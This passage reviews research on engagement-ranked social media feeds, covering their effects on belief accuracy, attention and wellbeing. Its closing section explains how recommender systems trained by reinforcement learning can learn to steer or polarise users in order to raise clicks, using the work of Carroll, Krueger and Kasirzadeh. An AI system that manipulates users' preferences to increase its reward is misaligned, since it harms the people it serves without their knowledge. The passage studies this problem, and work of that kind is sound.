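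An experiment can distinguish between these explanations. Researchers ask some participants to rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline, then ask everyone which political or COVID-19 headlines they would share. This reminder about accuracy should make no difference to people who already know that they are sharing falsehoods. In a series of these experiments, the reminded participants chose to share relatively less false content. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand pooled their experiments in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* and found no significant difference in the effect between liberals and conservatives, although conservatives chose lower-quality news to share without a reminder.

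These experiments support the idea that people share without thinking, but they don't show that engagement ranking is to blame. Participants were inattentive even though they were answering a survey and no recommender system chose the headlines. Inattention is also only part of the explanation. Marie and Petersen's participants said they shared stories partly because they wanted their followers to like them, and a reminder about accuracy doesn't remove that motive.

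How much such reminders achieve in ordinary life is also disputed. During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues paid people to deactivate their Facebook accounts and sent some of them four messages, one of which explained how to check for misinformation (*Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, 2024). Partway through, those who got the messages judged political headlines slightly better than those who did not, by 0.08 standard deviations, but this advantage had disappeared ten days later.

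Arceneaux and colleagues point out that the studies that found a benefit measured it immediately after giving the advice, so it may fade quickly. Their own test was indirect, though, because it measured knowledge instead of sharing and the other three messages were about addiction, privacy and civility.

### Short videos and concentration

Some people also worry that short videos weaken the ability to concentrate on anything longer. *Taming the endless scroll?* (Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies of people aged 25 or under. Heavy viewing, typically at least four hours a day, was associated with more inattention (a standardised coefficient of about 0.30), more impulsivity (0.25) and poorer working memory (−0.75).

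These results are almost entirely correlational. In 88% of the studies, researchers surveyed people only once, so they could not tell whether watching videos made people inattentive or whether inattentive people watched more videos. None used phone records to measure viewing, and definitions of excessive use ranged from more than two hours a day to more than seven. Ebster and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low for 12 studies and very low for the other 30. The review's participant totals are also inconsistent, with 46,912 in the abstract and 29,600 in the results.

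One study in the review recorded the brain activity of 29 Austrian students while they watched for a rare shape on a screen. The 14 heavy viewers had a weaker response to the shape than the 15 lighter viewers, which researchers usually interpret as reduced attention. Because the students had chosen their own viewing habits, the study, like the questionnaire research, can't show that heavy viewing caused the difference.

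*Swiping Disrupts Switching* reports an experiment on the short-term effects of watching short videos. Participants switched between tasks, and a cue before each one told them which was next. More time between the cue and the task normally helps people prepare. It helped participants who had just watched a documentary or no video, but not those who had just watched short videos. The paper describes this as preliminary evidence of a temporary effect on preparation, and reports finding no general loss of mental flexibility.

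None of this isolates the effect of engagement ranking. Apps such as TikTok personalise what each user sees, but they also have endless scrolling and rapid changes of subject, which a chronological feed of fifteen-second clips would have too.

### Five ways to choose three arguments

The most direct test of whether ranking affects beliefs is an experiment in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2024). The 2026 version, published at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, has the same main findings. The researchers built a miniature platform in two stages, with equal numbers of American liberals and conservatives as participants.

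In the first stage, 500 people judged 72 short arguments, which the researchers had paraphrased from real posts on X, Facebook, Reddit and the debating site Kialo. The arguments covered six topics, with six for and six against each. Three topics were matters of opinion: whether platforms should ever remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity. The other three were forecasts of share prices, global temperature and President Biden's approval rating in July 2023, all unknown at the time.

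Participants could upvote, downvote or pass on each argument. They upvoted 57% of the arguments that agreed with their existing view and 24% of those that didn't. Toxic arguments received more total votes (upvotes plus downvotes), while words expressing certainty made no significant difference.

In the second stage, 1,000 new people gave their opinion on each topic on a scale from 0 to 100, read a feed of three arguments about it, and then gave their opinion again. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five ranking rules, which used the votes from the first stage:

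| Rule | The three arguments shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three of the twelve |
| Total engagement | Those with the most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Own-side approval | Those with the most upvotes from the reader's political side |
| Bridging | Those with the most even balance of liberal and conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence | Those with the most upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side |

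Burton and colleagues consider own-side approval the rule closest to a commercial platform's personalised ranking. The intelligence rule is meant to find arguments that one side appreciates and the other has neglected, in case they contain inconvenient facts.

### Scoring consensus and accuracy

For the three opinion topics, the researchers measured consensus by the variance of people's answers, which falls as the answers move closer together. For the forecasts, they measured two kinds of error. An event that happened counted as 100 and one that didn't counted as 0. Then:

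collective error = (truth − average answer)²

average individual error = average of (truth − each person's answer)²

Suppose two people estimate the chance of a record-hot July. The record did happen, so the correct answer is 100. The table shows their estimates before and after two imaginary feeds.

| | Before | After feed A | After feed B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 40 | 70 | 50 |
| Second person | 80 | 70 | 50 |
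| Variance | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Collective error | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 |
| Average individual error | 2,000 | 900 | 2,500 |

Both feeds bring the pair into complete agreement, but feed B leaves them further from the truth than before. This is why Burton and colleagues tested a rule designed for accuracy as well as one designed for agreement.

To compare the rules, they drew 10,000 groups of 100 people from the participants assigned to each one and measured how each group's scores changed. They then calculated how often a random group under one rule did better than a random group under another. A figure of 50% means the two rules did equally well.

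| Compared with | Bridging gave more consensus | Intelligence gave lower collective error | Intelligence gave lower individual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Own-side approval | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging | | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence | 33% | | |

Feeds ranked by own-side approval did worst on average for consensus and for both kinds of accuracy. Yet the people who saw them rated them 0.30 to 0.71 standard deviations more insightful than people who saw other feeds rated theirs, and gave them more upvotes and fewer downvotes.

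The alternatives had mixed results. Bridging produced more agreement than own-side approval but less than the other three rules, including random selection. The intelligence rule scored higher on accuracy than every other rule except total engagement, which scored much higher. In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized*, Jason Burton says the intelligence rule improved accuracy compared with "both random and engagement-based ranking", which is true of the personalised engagement rule but not of total engagement.

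The success of total engagement is hard to reconcile with the simple view that engagement ranking makes beliefs less accurate. Readers found its posts the least civil and the most emotional, and less insightful than those chosen by bridging or the intelligence rule. But everyone under total engagement saw the same three arguments on each topic, so its accuracy score depends on just nine posts. If the most provocative arguments about share prices happened to favour the right answer, the rule would score well by luck.

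### How strong is the evidence that the feeds misled people?

Burton and colleagues describe their effects as large, but they measured them against differences between groups of 100, where most differences between individuals average out. Each rule had about 200 participants, and the spread among groups of 100 drawn from them is roughly equal to the uncertainty in the full sample's result. A figure of 65% on a single topic would therefore be weak evidence, because two equally good rules would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 35% of the time. Even a figure of 80% would correspond to a difference of only about 0.08 standard deviations between individuals. The figures in the table are averages over three topics, and results varied widely by topic, so the averages may hide a clearer effect on one of them.

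The experiment provides convincing evidence that people found the own-side feed insightful, because the researchers compared individuals' ratings using standard statistical tests. The evidence that the feed made their beliefs worse is only tentative. Still, these results are enough to show why a platform shouldn't treat a high insight rating as proof that users are learning something true.

The experiment was also very different from a real feed. Participants read three written arguments on a topic and reported their opinion straight afterwards, while a user of Facebook or TikTok may see hundreds of posts, many from friends and most about something else. The researchers personalised the feed by sorting people into two political camps, and every ranking rule chose from the same balanced set of arguments. The experiment could not test whether ranking drives reasoned argument out of a feed,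 because the researchers had filled the feed with arguments. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026), one of the researchers, Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, says they deliberately simplified the algorithms as a first step.

A real feed could have larger effects, since people see it every day. ROC HCI's *Can Randomness Fix Social Media?* summarises experiments in which repeated exposure often moved people's beliefs towards the views they saw, and adding randomness to the recommendations weakened this effect. But people outside an experiment can ignore posts, argue with friends or hear the facts on the radio.

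### Beliefs outside the laboratory

The best field evidence shows little effect on false beliefs. In the study of like-minded sources on Facebook, researchers cut the content 23,377 users saw from such sources by about a third during the 2020 American election. They saw less uncivil language and more content from sources on the other side, but their belief in false claims did not measurably change. The experiment resembles a move away from Burton's own-side rule, but it left the rest of Facebook's ranking in place and changed only some people's feeds.

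Li, Bond and colleagues (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, examined total social media use instead. They surveyed Americans repeatedly during the 2020 election and the COVID-19 pandemic, and obtained app and website records from 624 people in the first survey and 1,010 in the second. Before each round, they picked true and false claims from stories spreading widely on social media. They scored how well people could tell the two apart on a scale from 0 to 1, where guessing would earn 0.5.

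The average score was about 0.75, and heavier use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram did not significantly lower it. People who reported using YouTube more, or Twitter more during the pandemic, scored very slightly higher, but this difference disappeared when the researchers used the recorded data.

This study is correlational, and time on a platform is a crude measure of what people see there. Two people could each spend an hour on YouTube, one watching lectures on vaccines and the other watching conspiracy theories. The result makes a large, general effect of social media on false belief unlikely, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small group of heavy consumers of misinformation could still hold far more false beliefs than everyone else.

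### What people learn from feeds

People who leave a platform stop seeing both its news and its falsehoods. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) measured the overall effect in the largest experiment of this kind. They recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and paid a random 27% of them $150 each to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest $25 each to stay off for one week.

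Leaving Facebook had no significant effect on a combined index of knowledge. Further analysis suggested that two changes offset each other in the index, as people knew less about general news but may also have believed less of the misinformation circulating online. The second change is less certain, and Li and colleagues describe it as modestly lower belief in three false claims. The participants were also unusual, since Facebook invited 10.6 million people to find them.

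The French experiment gave a clearer result on news. Arceneaux and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 2,246 Facebook users to deactivate their accounts, and later asked everyone to judge twelve headlines, half of them true. Those who left Facebook without receiving any messages scored 0.07 standard deviations lower on political news, mainly because they recognised fewer true stories. They were no more or less likely to believe false ones, and their knowledge of sport and entertainment did not change.

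Combining this result with earlier deactivation studies, the researchers estimate that leaving Facebook lowers political knowledge by 0.09 standard deviations. An average person would fall to about the 46th percentile. Leaving completely may have a larger effect, because only 35–38% of the French participants told to leave said they had not checked their feeds at all. The same studies found that leaving also made people slightly happier.

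Arceneaux and colleagues suggest that Facebook informs people who don't look for news themselves, for example when a cousin posts about an election. In their experiment, people who left Facebook reported spending less time on political news, so they don't seem to have replaced it with other news sources.

This is a benefit of social media, but it doesn't vindicate engagement ranking. Deactivation studies compare using Facebook with not using it, and a feed ranked differently might have delivered the same news or more of it. Recognising that an event happened also takes less than understanding the arguments about it.

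Altay and colleagues tested a more deliberate way of getting news. They asked 3,395 Instagram and WhatsApp users in France and Germany to follow two accounts for two weeks with notifications on. A randomly chosen group followed reputable news organisations, while the others followed accounts about subjects such as cooking or cinema. The news group gained slightly more knowledge of current affairs (0.07 standard deviations) and became slightly better at telling true stories from false ones (0.06). This second improvement came from recognising true stories better, as the group did not become more sceptical of false ones.

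The people who learned more in Altay and colleagues' study did not feel better informed, whereas Burton's participants found the own-side feed insightful even though it gave them the least accurate beliefs. Altay and colleagues achieved these gains without changing any platform's ranking. On WhatsApp, participants had to open a separate tab to read the news, which came from organisations they had chosen to follow at the researchers' request.

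## What do feeds do to their users' wellbeing?

People who left Facebook in the deactivation experiments knew slightly less about politics but were slightly happier. Both changes came from leaving the whole platform, so they do not measure the effect of the feed alone.

Arguments about wellbeing often mix up three questions. The first is whether using a platform at all makes people better or worse off. Researchers can test this by paying a random group to leave, or by comparing places that gained access at different times. The second is whether people are worse off for using a platform more than they intend, which calls for an experiment that removes only the unwanted use. The third is whether the ranking system itself affects wellbeing. To test this, researchers have to change the ranking while people keep using the same platform, and very few have done so.

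### Leaving Facebook and Instagram

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid 580 people to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections, and compared them with 1,081 who kept their accounts. Those who deactivated reported higher wellbeing. According to *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020), they also spent more time with family and friends and watching television, and still used Facebook much less after the experiment ended.

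*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) used the far larger experiment conducted before the 2020 presidential election. Participants reported how much of the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious, and the researchers combined the answers into one index. The control group also deactivated their accounts for a week, so everybody knew they were in a deactivation study. This reduces the risk that people reported feeling better only because they thought they should.

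| | Participants | Time away | Improvement (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 1,661 | 4 weeks | 0.09 |
| Facebook, 2020 | 19,857 | 5 weeks more than controls | 0.060 |
| Instagram, 2020 | 15,585 | 5 weeks more than controls | 0.041 |

These effects are small. Leaving Facebook in 2020 would move an average person from the 50th percentile of emotional state to about the 52nd. Psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve wellbeing by an average of 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram about 15%. The Instagram result was also not significant at the preregistered threshold after correction for the many outcomes tested.

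The effects on some people may be much larger than the averages. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, more than twice as much as any other group. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs replication. The 0.111 average could mean that all of these women improved slightly, or that one in ten improved by about 1.1 standard deviations and the rest did not change.

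Participants also spent most of the freed time on other apps. People who left Facebook used it for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. People who left Instagram spent all of the freed time on other apps. The experiment therefore compares Facebook or Instagram with a mixture of other activities such as TikTok, YouTube and web browsing. If those apps affect mood in similar ways, the results understate the effect of social media as a whole.

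Besides the unusual sample, the timing is a concern because the election might have made the feeds especially stressful. But the effects did not differ significantly for people who were more involved in politics.

### Facebook's arrival at colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) examines what happens when a whole community joins Facebook, which experiments that pay scattered individuals to leave cannot show. It combines the dates on which Facebook opened to 775 American colleges between 2004 and 2006 with 17 rounds of a national student health survey.

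Their method compares changes over time. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises from 10 to 14 at a college that gets Facebook between two surveys, and from 11 to 13 at a college that is still waiting for it. The estimated effect of Facebook is

(14 − 10) − (13 − 11) = 2

Subtracting one college's change in mental health from the other's removes lasting differences between the colleges and any national trend that affects both. This relies on the assumption that, without Facebook, mental health would have changed by the same amount at each. The researchers also tested versions of the analysis that allow for different trends, and compared students at the same college who had had access for different lengths of time.

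Facebook's arrival worsened the index by 0.085 standard deviations. This is about 22% of the effect of losing a job, and equivalent to the share of students with depression rising from 25% to 27%. The harm grew with exposure over the two and a half years of data. It was larger for students who were likely to compare themselves unfavourably with their peers, such as those who lived off campus or came from poorer families. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank, but not about their peers' other drug use, which fits what people posted on Facebook at the time.

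Allcott and colleagues point out that Facebook had no news feed then. An engagement-ranked feed therefore cannot explain the harm. Students could make themselves miserable by visiting one another's profiles, and a chronological feed of the same party photographs might have the same effect.

### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta ran its own deactivation study, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey firm Nielsen. The study became public through filings in a lawsuit by American school districts. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) quotes internal documents in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. The filings allege that Meta then called off further work instead of publishing the results.

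Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*. Internally, the company objected that the "media narrative" about Facebook had influenced participants. At least one employee disagreed, writing that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", according to Firstpost.

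The objection is reasonable, because people who have read that Facebook is bad for them, and who know they have just given it up, may expect to feel better and answer accordingly. This problem affects every deactivation study, but the 2020 election experiment, whose design reduces it, still found a small improvement. Several Meta researchers co-wrote the study, and the academics had the final say over the analysis.

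Project Mercury adds little to other studies' findings on the size of the effect. The public filings give no figures for how much people improved, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta accused of burying internal study*, and the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote. The documents reveal more about what Meta's staff believed and what the company decided to do with it.

### Paying for a platform to disappear

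People have to be paid to leave Facebook, which is odd if leaving makes them happier. One explanation is that they lack self-control. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, that people may use a platform mainly because everyone around them does.

Researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students to value four weeks of TikTok or Instagram in three situations. The students first said how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their own account while everyone else kept theirs. They then answered the same question assuming that the researchers had asked all the other participating students at their university to deactivate too. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to be paid, for themselves and all those students to deactivate together. To encourage honest answers, the researchers told the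 students that their choices might be carried out, depending on a randomly drawn offer.

| Average value to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping their account while others keep theirs | $55 | $47 |
| Keeping it when the others have been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Everyone keeping their accounts, compared with everyone leaving | −$24 | −$6 |

The first and last rows measure different things:

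value of using a platform = wellbeing as a user − wellbeing as the one person without it

value of the platform existing = wellbeing as a user − wellbeing if nobody has it

The average user is $24 worse off than if nobody on campus had TikTok, but would lose another $55 by quitting alone, so staying is the sensible choice. Together, these figures imply that being the only person without TikTok is $79 worse than being on a campus where nobody has it.

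This is a serious problem for anyone who treats use as evidence of benefit. The consumer surplus estimates that defenders of social media cite are like the first row, since they take everybody else's use as given. Users can be caught in this trap without being impulsive or mistaken. Non-users suffer too. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, reports that 83% of the students who did not use TikTok would pay something for a campus-wide deactivation.

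Some students might have been expressing a dislike of technology companies, or of friends who stare at their phones. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, where being left out matters less. Students placed a large positive value on map apps, even when the choice covered everyone. Among people who kept using a platform they wished would go away, fear of missing out was the most common main reason, given by 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users.

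The result is more convincing for TikTok, where 60% of users put a negative value on the platform's existence, than for Instagram, where 46% did. It also comes from a self-selected group. Bursztyn and colleagues report that only 57% of the people who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in the deactivation study. Only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok, so some of those who would pay for a month without the platform apparently want it back afterwards.

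The experiment varied who would be on the platform, but not how the platform ranked posts. A student who joins Instagram to avoid missing party invitations would face the same pressure if the feed were chronological.

### The dispute over teenagers

The psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Jean Twenge argue that the mass adoption of smartphones and social media was a major cause of the decline in teenagers' mental health. In the United States, depression, self-harm and suicide among teenagers have all risen since about 2012, when these technologies were spreading quickly. Haidt and Twenge also argue that the harm is greater for girls, and that teenagers who stay off social media suffer too because their friends' social lives have moved there, so quitting alone would not have the same effect as quitting together.

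Their critics include the psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski. In 2019, Orben and Przybylski found that digital technology use was associated with at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' wellbeing, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Odgers has argued that unhappiness may lead teenagers to use social media more, rather than the reverse. Critics also argue that if social media were the main cause of such a large decline, quitting would have helped much more than it did in the trials, where the effects were small.

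Critics of the 2019 figure reply that it combines many kinds of screen use and both sexes, so the average could hide a strong effect of Instagram on girls. The 0.111 effect for young women who left Instagram is consistent with this, although those women were adults. Correlations are weak evidence for either side. When Allcott and colleagues applied standard non-experimental methods to their own participants, the estimates were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

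Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the best answer to the argument from small trials. Haidt and Twenge's claim is about children who use social media for years and grow up among others who do the same. The trials mostly ask adults who have used it for years to stop for a few weeks while their friends continue. A few weeks may not be long enough for a girl to lose the habit of comparing herself with influencers.

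Felton defines the difference in scale formally. For each person, let the outcome be a depression score:

effect of quitting alone = average of (score if only that person quits − score if nobody quits)

effect of everyone quitting = average of (score if everybody quits − score if nobody quits)

Suppose a girl's score is 10 while everyone in her school uses social media. If she quits alone, it falls only to 9.5, because her friends still show her posts at lunch and arrange to meet without her. If the whole school quits, it falls to 8. A trial that recruits her alone will find an effect of half a point, a quarter of the effect of the whole school quitting. Felton compares this to one person giving up cigarettes in a badly ventilated building full of smokers, but stresses that the analogy is not a claim about how harmful social media is.

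Small trial effects therefore do not refute Haidt and Twenge, but this argument is not evidence that they are right. Felton does not endorse their full claim and notes that economic conditions have plausibly harmed teenagers too. The college study provides a rough check because it measured the effect of joining Facebook on whole communities. Its estimate of 0.085 is close to the 0.09 from the 2018 experiment that paid individuals to leave Facebook, so it does not suggest that community-wide effects are several times larger. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies used different measures and college students' use of Facebook in 2005 had little in common with a 13-year-old's use of TikTok.

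For now, the case that social media harms some girls and young women is considerably stronger than the case that it explains most of the decline in young people's mental health. The mental health of Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 standard deviations on a standard scale of distress between 2008 and 2022. The estimated benefit of leaving Instagram for five weeks, for people of that age, is about 17% as large. This doesn't mean Instagram caused 17% of the decline, because spending five weeks away from one app is very different from undoing fifteen years of its spread through a population.

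*Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research suggesting that parents, schools and the age at which children start using social media could be as important as restricting access.

Since December 2025, Australia has required major platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The law could have provided the large-scale test that the trials lack, but so far most teenagers have stayed on the platforms. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) reports a study in the British Medical Journal that followed 408 adolescents aged 12 to 17 from before the law took effect until three months after. More than 85% of the under-16s were still using restricted platforms. Between 15% and 19% of the adolescents used a fake account, and between 9% and 29% used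 somebody else's.

Daily social media use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds and fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds. The law has barely changed how much teenagers use social media, so surveys cannot yet show whether using less would make them happier. Later surveys could be much more informative if enforcement improves, especially if whole friendship groups leave social media at once.

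### Unwanted use and passive use

Two other ideas could explain why average effects are small: perhaps only excessive use is harmful, or only passive use.

Evidence on excessive use is mostly indirect. The 2020 time-limit experiment showed that people use these apps more than they would choose in advance, but not that the extra minutes make them unhappy. Braghieri and colleagues count this experiment among three in which social media use lowered self-reported wellbeing. However, all three paid people to cut down, and people paid by the hour have a reason to give up use they enjoy as well as use they regret.

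Full deactivation also removes the uses people want to keep. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* notes that most people who want to cut back have narrower aims, such as scrolling the news feed less while still posting in a university group. Such a student may gain more from a tool that removes only the scrolling than from leaving the platform.

The distinction between active and passive use has had more influence on platforms. Its proponents hold that talking to people online is good for users, while scrolling through other people's posts without interacting makes them envious. Early experiments gave this view some support. In one that Allcott and colleagues list, Deters and Mehl asked some of 86 students to post more status updates for a week, and those students became less lonely. A 2015 study by Verduyn and colleagues found that passive Facebook use lowered people's mood.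 Zuckerberg relied on research of this kind to justify Facebook's 2018 ranking change.

The idea has not held up well since then as a general rule. Godard and Holtzman's 2024 meta-analysis of 141 studies found that most associations between active or passive use and mental health were negligible. The categories are also too broad. "Active" covers both comforting a bereaved friend and insulting a stranger, and "passive" covers both envying an influencer and watching a lecture on vaccines.

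Active use can also be part of losing control. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) studied people who said they could not control their use and it was damaging their lives. They received 27.4% more notifications than other users and responded to a larger share of them, particularly those about replies to their own comments. These differences were small and the study was correlational, but they raise doubts about Facebook's practice of counting each reply as a sign of meaningful interaction.

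### What would isolate the effect of ranking?

Hardly any of this evidence concerns ranking. The deactivation trials removed the whole platform, the college study covers a period before the feed existed, and the student experiment changed only who else would be on the platform. The Twitter audit did compare rankings, but it recorded readers' reactions to single tweets, which may not last beyond the session. The Bluesky trial measured enjoyment of the platform rather than wellbeing. A six-month trial of alternative rankings found no detectable change in wellbeing.

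A better study would change only the order of posts and keep the app, the notifications and the pool of available posts the same. It would also have to account for time spent on the app. If people with a chronological feed become happier, it could be because the posts they saw were less upsetting, or because they spent less time on the app and went to bed earlier. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding a third group that keeps engagement ranking but has a time limit, set so that its members use the app for as long as the chronological group does. Any remaining difference between those two groups would come from what their feeds contained.

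The study would also need to change the feeds of people who know each other. Felton recommends randomising whole schools for questions of this kind. Every student could get the new ranking in some schools, half in others, and none in the rest. The half-and-half schools would show whether classmates with the new feed affect students who keep the old one.

An effect as small as those in the deactivation trials would require a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

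2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people. If d is 0.06, that is roughly 4,400. Students at the same school resemble each other, so randomising by school raises the number by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of students per school and ρ is the share of the variation in wellbeing that lies between schools. With 100 students per school and a ρ of 0.02, the factor is about 3, and each group needs around 13,000 students at 130 schools. Good baseline surveys would bring this down.

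Changing a feed's ranking might well affect wellbeing less than leaving the platform does, and halving the effect size (d) would quadruple the sample a study needs. Platforms routinely test ranking changes on even larger samples, but they usually assign users individually and judge the results within weeks by whether people come back.

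## Do recommender systems manipulate their users?

If a new ranking brings people back more often, it may be showing them posts that suit them better, or it may have caused a preference shift, which is a change in what users want caused by what the system shows them. Some shifts are harmless or welcome, as when someone enjoys a documentary about octopuses and wants to see another. Manipulation is a more serious charge, and assessing it requires a definition that works for software.

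### Four tests

When one person manipulates another, the manipulator usually wants something. A ranking system has no obvious wishes, and its engineers may never have meant to change anybody's mind. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they depend on four things:

- Incentive: changing people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences would increase the reward the system receives in training.
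- Intent: the system acts on that incentive systematically, as if it were planning, and not by accident.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

Intent is the hardest criterion for manipulation to apply to software. Carroll and colleagues stress that the word does not imply that a system has a mind, or relieve its designers of responsibility. One test they discuss is whether the system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose a feed shows a man angry posts. If it shows them because he already clicks on them, it would keep doing so even if they never affected him. If it is steering him, showing the posts because they make him angrier and he clicks more when he is angrier, it would stop once they lost that effect.

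Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) argue in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* that covertness is a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation. It helps separate manipulation from persuasion, in which people know that someone is trying to influence them and accept it. But some manipulation is open. A father who tells his daughter that he will be all alone at Christmas may be manipulating her even though he hides nothing.

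Judging whether a recommender system has harmed its users requires a comparison, and people disagree about which one to use. If we compare users with their former selves, every change counts as harm, including learning something from the news. If we compare them with people who had no recommender system, we have to decide what those people would have had instead. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people beforehand what they want, such as how much time they hope to spend on Facebook next month, and asking afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. This is less arbitrary than letting a researcher decide, but someone whose feed has drawn them into a conspiracy theory may wholeheartedly approve of the change.

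Some researchers treat all intentional influence as manipulation, which avoids the problem of telling the two apart. By that definition, software that chooses maths exercises to help a pupil learn would be manipulative, even if the pupil had asked for help.

### Why looking ahead can reward steering

Suppose a system recommends one video per round. If it serves a user's present tastes, it gets an average of 0.5 clicks a round. It could instead steer the user towards a conspiracy-theory series with hundreds of episodes. The user is lukewarm at first, so steering gets only 0.3 clicks a round for five rounds, but 0.8 a round after that.

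| Rounds counted | Clicks from serving present tastes | Clicks from steering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 13.5 |

A system that learns to maximise only the next click never steers the user, because steering lowers the chance of that click from 0.5 to 0.3. But steering brings more clicks over 20 rounds, so a system that learns to maximise that total does better by steering. Developers usually train such a system with reinforcement learning, in which software tries sequences of actions and learns which bring the most total reward.

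Engineers often make later rewards count for less, by multiplying the weight of each round by a discount factor γ to get the weight of the next. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the first five carry a share 1 − γ⁵ of the total weight, so steering wins when

0.3(1 − γ⁵) + 0.8γ⁵ > 0.5

This is true whenever γ is above about 0.83. An engineer might choose γ for purely technical reasons, but that choice determines whether the system steers its users.

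With these numbers, the system has an incentive to change the user, but whether the change is harmful depends on what the user ends up wanting. The same numbers would fit a piano course that starts with five dull lessons. The incentive disappears if the new taste is no more profitable than the old one, or if the system cannot produce it.

Optimising over a longer horizon also has advantages. A misleading headline gets a click today but may drive the reader away within a month, and a system that optimises only for the immediate response never learns this. According to Carroll and colleagues, platforms first became interested in long-term optimisation partly to reduce clickbait.

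### A short-sighted system can still learn to steer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that an obvious safeguard, training the system to optimise only for the next click, can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive, for example by changing its users.

One experiment tested learners on a simple game. In each round, the learner either cooperates or defects. Defecting gains it half a point immediately but loses it a point in the next round. A learner that always defects averages −0.5 points a round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. A learner that optimises only for the current round should always defect, and learners with ordinary training almost always did.

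The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Cooperating was the better long-term strategy, so copies that happened to cooperate scored higher and were more likely to be kept and duplicated. Many populations ended up cooperating, although each learner still aimed only at the current round's reward.

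Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing a user an article on a topic increased that user's interest in the topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the system's predictions improved faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers had built some change in interests into the model, so the finding is only that the outer loop increased it. This increase appeared only in systems that predicted more than 60% of clicks correctly. A remedy that moved learners between environments, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions, worked in the game but not in the news model.

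Companies run a similar outer loop when they test several versions of a feed and keep the one with the best retention. Carroll and colleagues point out that this could favour long-term manipulation even if each version predicts only the next action. The strength of this pressure in practice is unknown, because product tests may select much less intensely than the simulation did.

### Simulated users who become more extreme

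*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines steering precisely. A system exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect users' preferences.

To see whether a standard algorithm would do this, they simulated giving each user 30 recommendations, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side raised partisan users' chance of clicking on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%.

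The algorithm learned a three-stage strategy. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they did click on. It did the reverse for right-wing users, and it showed centrists articles that matched their existing tastes because it could not polarise them.

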